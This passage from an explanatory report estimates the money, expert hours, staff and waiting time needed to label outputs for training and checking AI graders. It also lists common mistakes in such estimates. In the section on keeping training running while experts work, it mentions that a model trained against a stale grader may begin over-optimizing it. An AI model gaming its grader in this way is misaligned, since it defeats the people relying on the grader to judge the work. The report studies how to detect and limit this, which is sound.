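| $3 million | 20,000 | 37 minutes | 16% |
| $10 million | 67,000 | 2.1 hours | 36% |
| $30 million | 200,000 | 6.2 hours | 59% |
| $100 million | 670,000 | 21 hours | 81% |

The last column is the probability that the total is below the budget, assuming independent inputs and the factor of 21. Increasing the budget from $10 million to $100 million raises this probability from about one in three to four in five. No affordable budget is certain to be enough while N and t are this uncertain.

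The $1 billion run is an assumption about the near future. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the most expensive training run to date, which have risen from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions now. One percent of a $300 million run is $3 million, the amount in the first row, which would pay for 37 minutes per review. That would be enough time to skim an output but not to find a subtle error in it.

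The cost of the final run is only part of what developers spend on training. OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and possibly $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. One percent of $19 billion would pay for about 1.3 million hours at $150†, enough for roughly ten runs like the worked example. The estimate depends more on whether the 1% applies to one run or to a year's spending than on whether it should be 1% or 2%.

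According to a later report by The Decoder, OpenAI's training expenses will reach nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade. One percent of that would pay for 29 million expert hours†, or about 15,000 person-years. At that scale, a developer would run out of qualified people to hire long before it had spent the money.

One percent could also be too low. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue expects AI companies to spend a significant fraction of their compute budgets on data, with total spending above $100 billion a year by 2030. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 while the computing cost of training grew 1.3-fold, though they attribute much of the growth in labelling costs to one fast-growing vendor and don't expect it to continue. But both figures cover all kinds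 of data, and a large share of the money pays people to write tasks, so a developer could spend more on data than on computing and still spend only 1% on judging the model's work.

The $150 an hour is also only what the expert receives. The bankers came through third-party vendors, according to The Decoder's *Bloomberg: OpenAI trains AI to take on junior banking tasks*, and vendors charge for recruiting and managing them. If the developer pays $200 for each hour that earns the expert $150, $10 million buys 50,000 hours and the time per review falls to about an hour and a half.

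### Staff, rounds and waiting

Labels can arrive too slowly even when a developer has enough money. Shlegeris distinguishes throughput, the number of labels the experts can produce in a given period, from latency, how long each label takes to arrive after the model produces the output. Hiring more experts raises throughput but shortens latency only up to a point.

If an expert does six useful hours a day, 90 working days yield 540 hours, so the worked estimate of 128,800 hours would need about 240 experts. Each would spend roughly 385 of their 540 hours reviewing. The central overhead of 40% assumes only 200 review hours per expert, so it is if anything a little high for this schedule.

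The figure of six hours a day assumes full-time staff. The bankers at OpenAI worked flexible schedules, and experts with other jobs may manage only ten hours a week. At that rate the developer needs about 720 people. If they are divided evenly among ten fields, it has to find 72 in each, and some fields may not have that many people who are both qualified and willing.

The delay depends on how the developer organises the run. Suppose the proxy grader gets its fresh labels in ten rounds of 1,000, and training stops while the experts work. Each round takes 12,880 expert hours, which 240 experts can finish in nine working days, so training stops for 90 working days, or 18 weeks, in total.

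Twice as many experts would halve the wait, but only until the length of a single review sets the limit. The central value of k assumes that a third expert joins only when the first two disagree, so some labels need two reviews one after the other:

**shortest round in days = 2 × t ÷ 6**

With 4-hour reviews, the minimum is 1.3 days per round, so the developer has plenty of room to speed up by hiring more experts. With 32-hour reviews, the minimum is 10.7 days per round, or 107 days over ten rounds, however many experts the developer hires. Having three experts review every output at once would halve that to 5.3 days per round but add about 310,000 hours to the total, because most of the third reviews would be redundant. When reviews are long, the developer therefore has to choose between saving expert hours and finishing sooner.

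Several changes reduce the waiting without adding reviewers:

- *Label the first batch before training starts.* In every version of the fine-tuned graders for which Ye and Benton give batch sizes, the first batch was twice as large as each later one. These labels are for the untrained model's outputs, so experts can produce them in advance. With ten rounds on that pattern, about 1,800 labels come first and 900 in each later round, and training waits about 74 days instead of 90.
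- *Keep training while the experts work.* This is safe only if the model doesn't change too much in the meantime. For the research plans, Ye and Benton updated the fine-tuned grader every 250 training steps. If a run completed 50 steps a day, a nine-day round would let the model take 450 steps against an old grader, which may be long enough for over-optimization to begin. Shlegeris also notes that this kind of training works worse as labels arrive later.
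- *Collect checks first.* A check for over-optimization needs only about 100 labels. If experts review those before the rest, the developer learns within a day or two whether to stop.

Experts also have nothing to do between rounds. If the model trains for two days between rounds and the developer keeps paying 240 experts, the idle time over the nine gaps comes to about 26,000 hours, or 20% of the whole estimate. A developer can avoid this by running two projects on alternating schedules, or by giving the experts other work, such as writing tasks.

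Production is slow too. The Decoder reports that each participant in OpenAI's banking project builds one financial model a week. At that pace, a hundred people would take about two years to build 10,000 of them†. The worked estimate leaves out these hours because it counts only judging, but the same people would often have to do both jobs.

### Common mistakes, and how to spot them

Anyone checking an estimate that someone else has made can look for these errors, most of which leave a trace in the published figures.

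- The estimate multiplies single values and gives no range. The usual sign is a total with three or four significant figures, or a conclusion that would reverse if the total were five times larger. A quick repair is to assume factors of 10 for N and 6 for t, which alone make the total uncertain by a factor of about 18. If the conclusion holds at both ends of that range, the missing ranges don't matter.

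- The range comes from multiplying all the low values together and then all the high ones. For the inputs here this gives 1,100 to 32 million hours. If the inputs are independent, the chance of a total below 1,100 is about 0.5%, and the chance of one above 32 million is about 0.15%. A range like this looks cautious but is nearly useless for planning, since almost any staffing decision fits inside it.

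- The estimate pairs an old label count with a modern review time. A million labels, as in Llama 2, at 4 hours each with the central k and overhead, come to 12.9 million hours. At $150 an hour, that is $1.9 billion, nearly twice the cost of a $1 billion run. When the labelling costs more than the training it supports, the estimator should ask whether the labels were originally quick comparisons of short replies. The opposite error is as easy to make. A thousand labels at five minutes each take 83 hours, but 1,000 is a plausible count only when each label is a careful judgment.

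- The estimate leaves out the labels used to select and check the grader. The sign is a label count that matches the size of a training set exactly. In Ye and Benton's rubric experiment with stories, this omission would make the count too low by a factor of 25. With fine-tuned graders the error is smaller. Removing the 2,500 checking labels from the central value of N lowers the total by a quarter.

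- The estimate converts money to hours without stating a wage. Ten million dollars buys 400,000 hours at $25, 67,000 at $150 and 25,000 at $400, so the choice of wage alone can move the answer 16-fold. Where the source gives no wage, the checker should recompute the total at two or three wages and see whether the work could be done by people who earn that much. A total that assumes $25 an hour and describes the reviewers as physicians is wrong somewhere. The checker should also find out whether the wage is what the expert receives or what the vendor charges.
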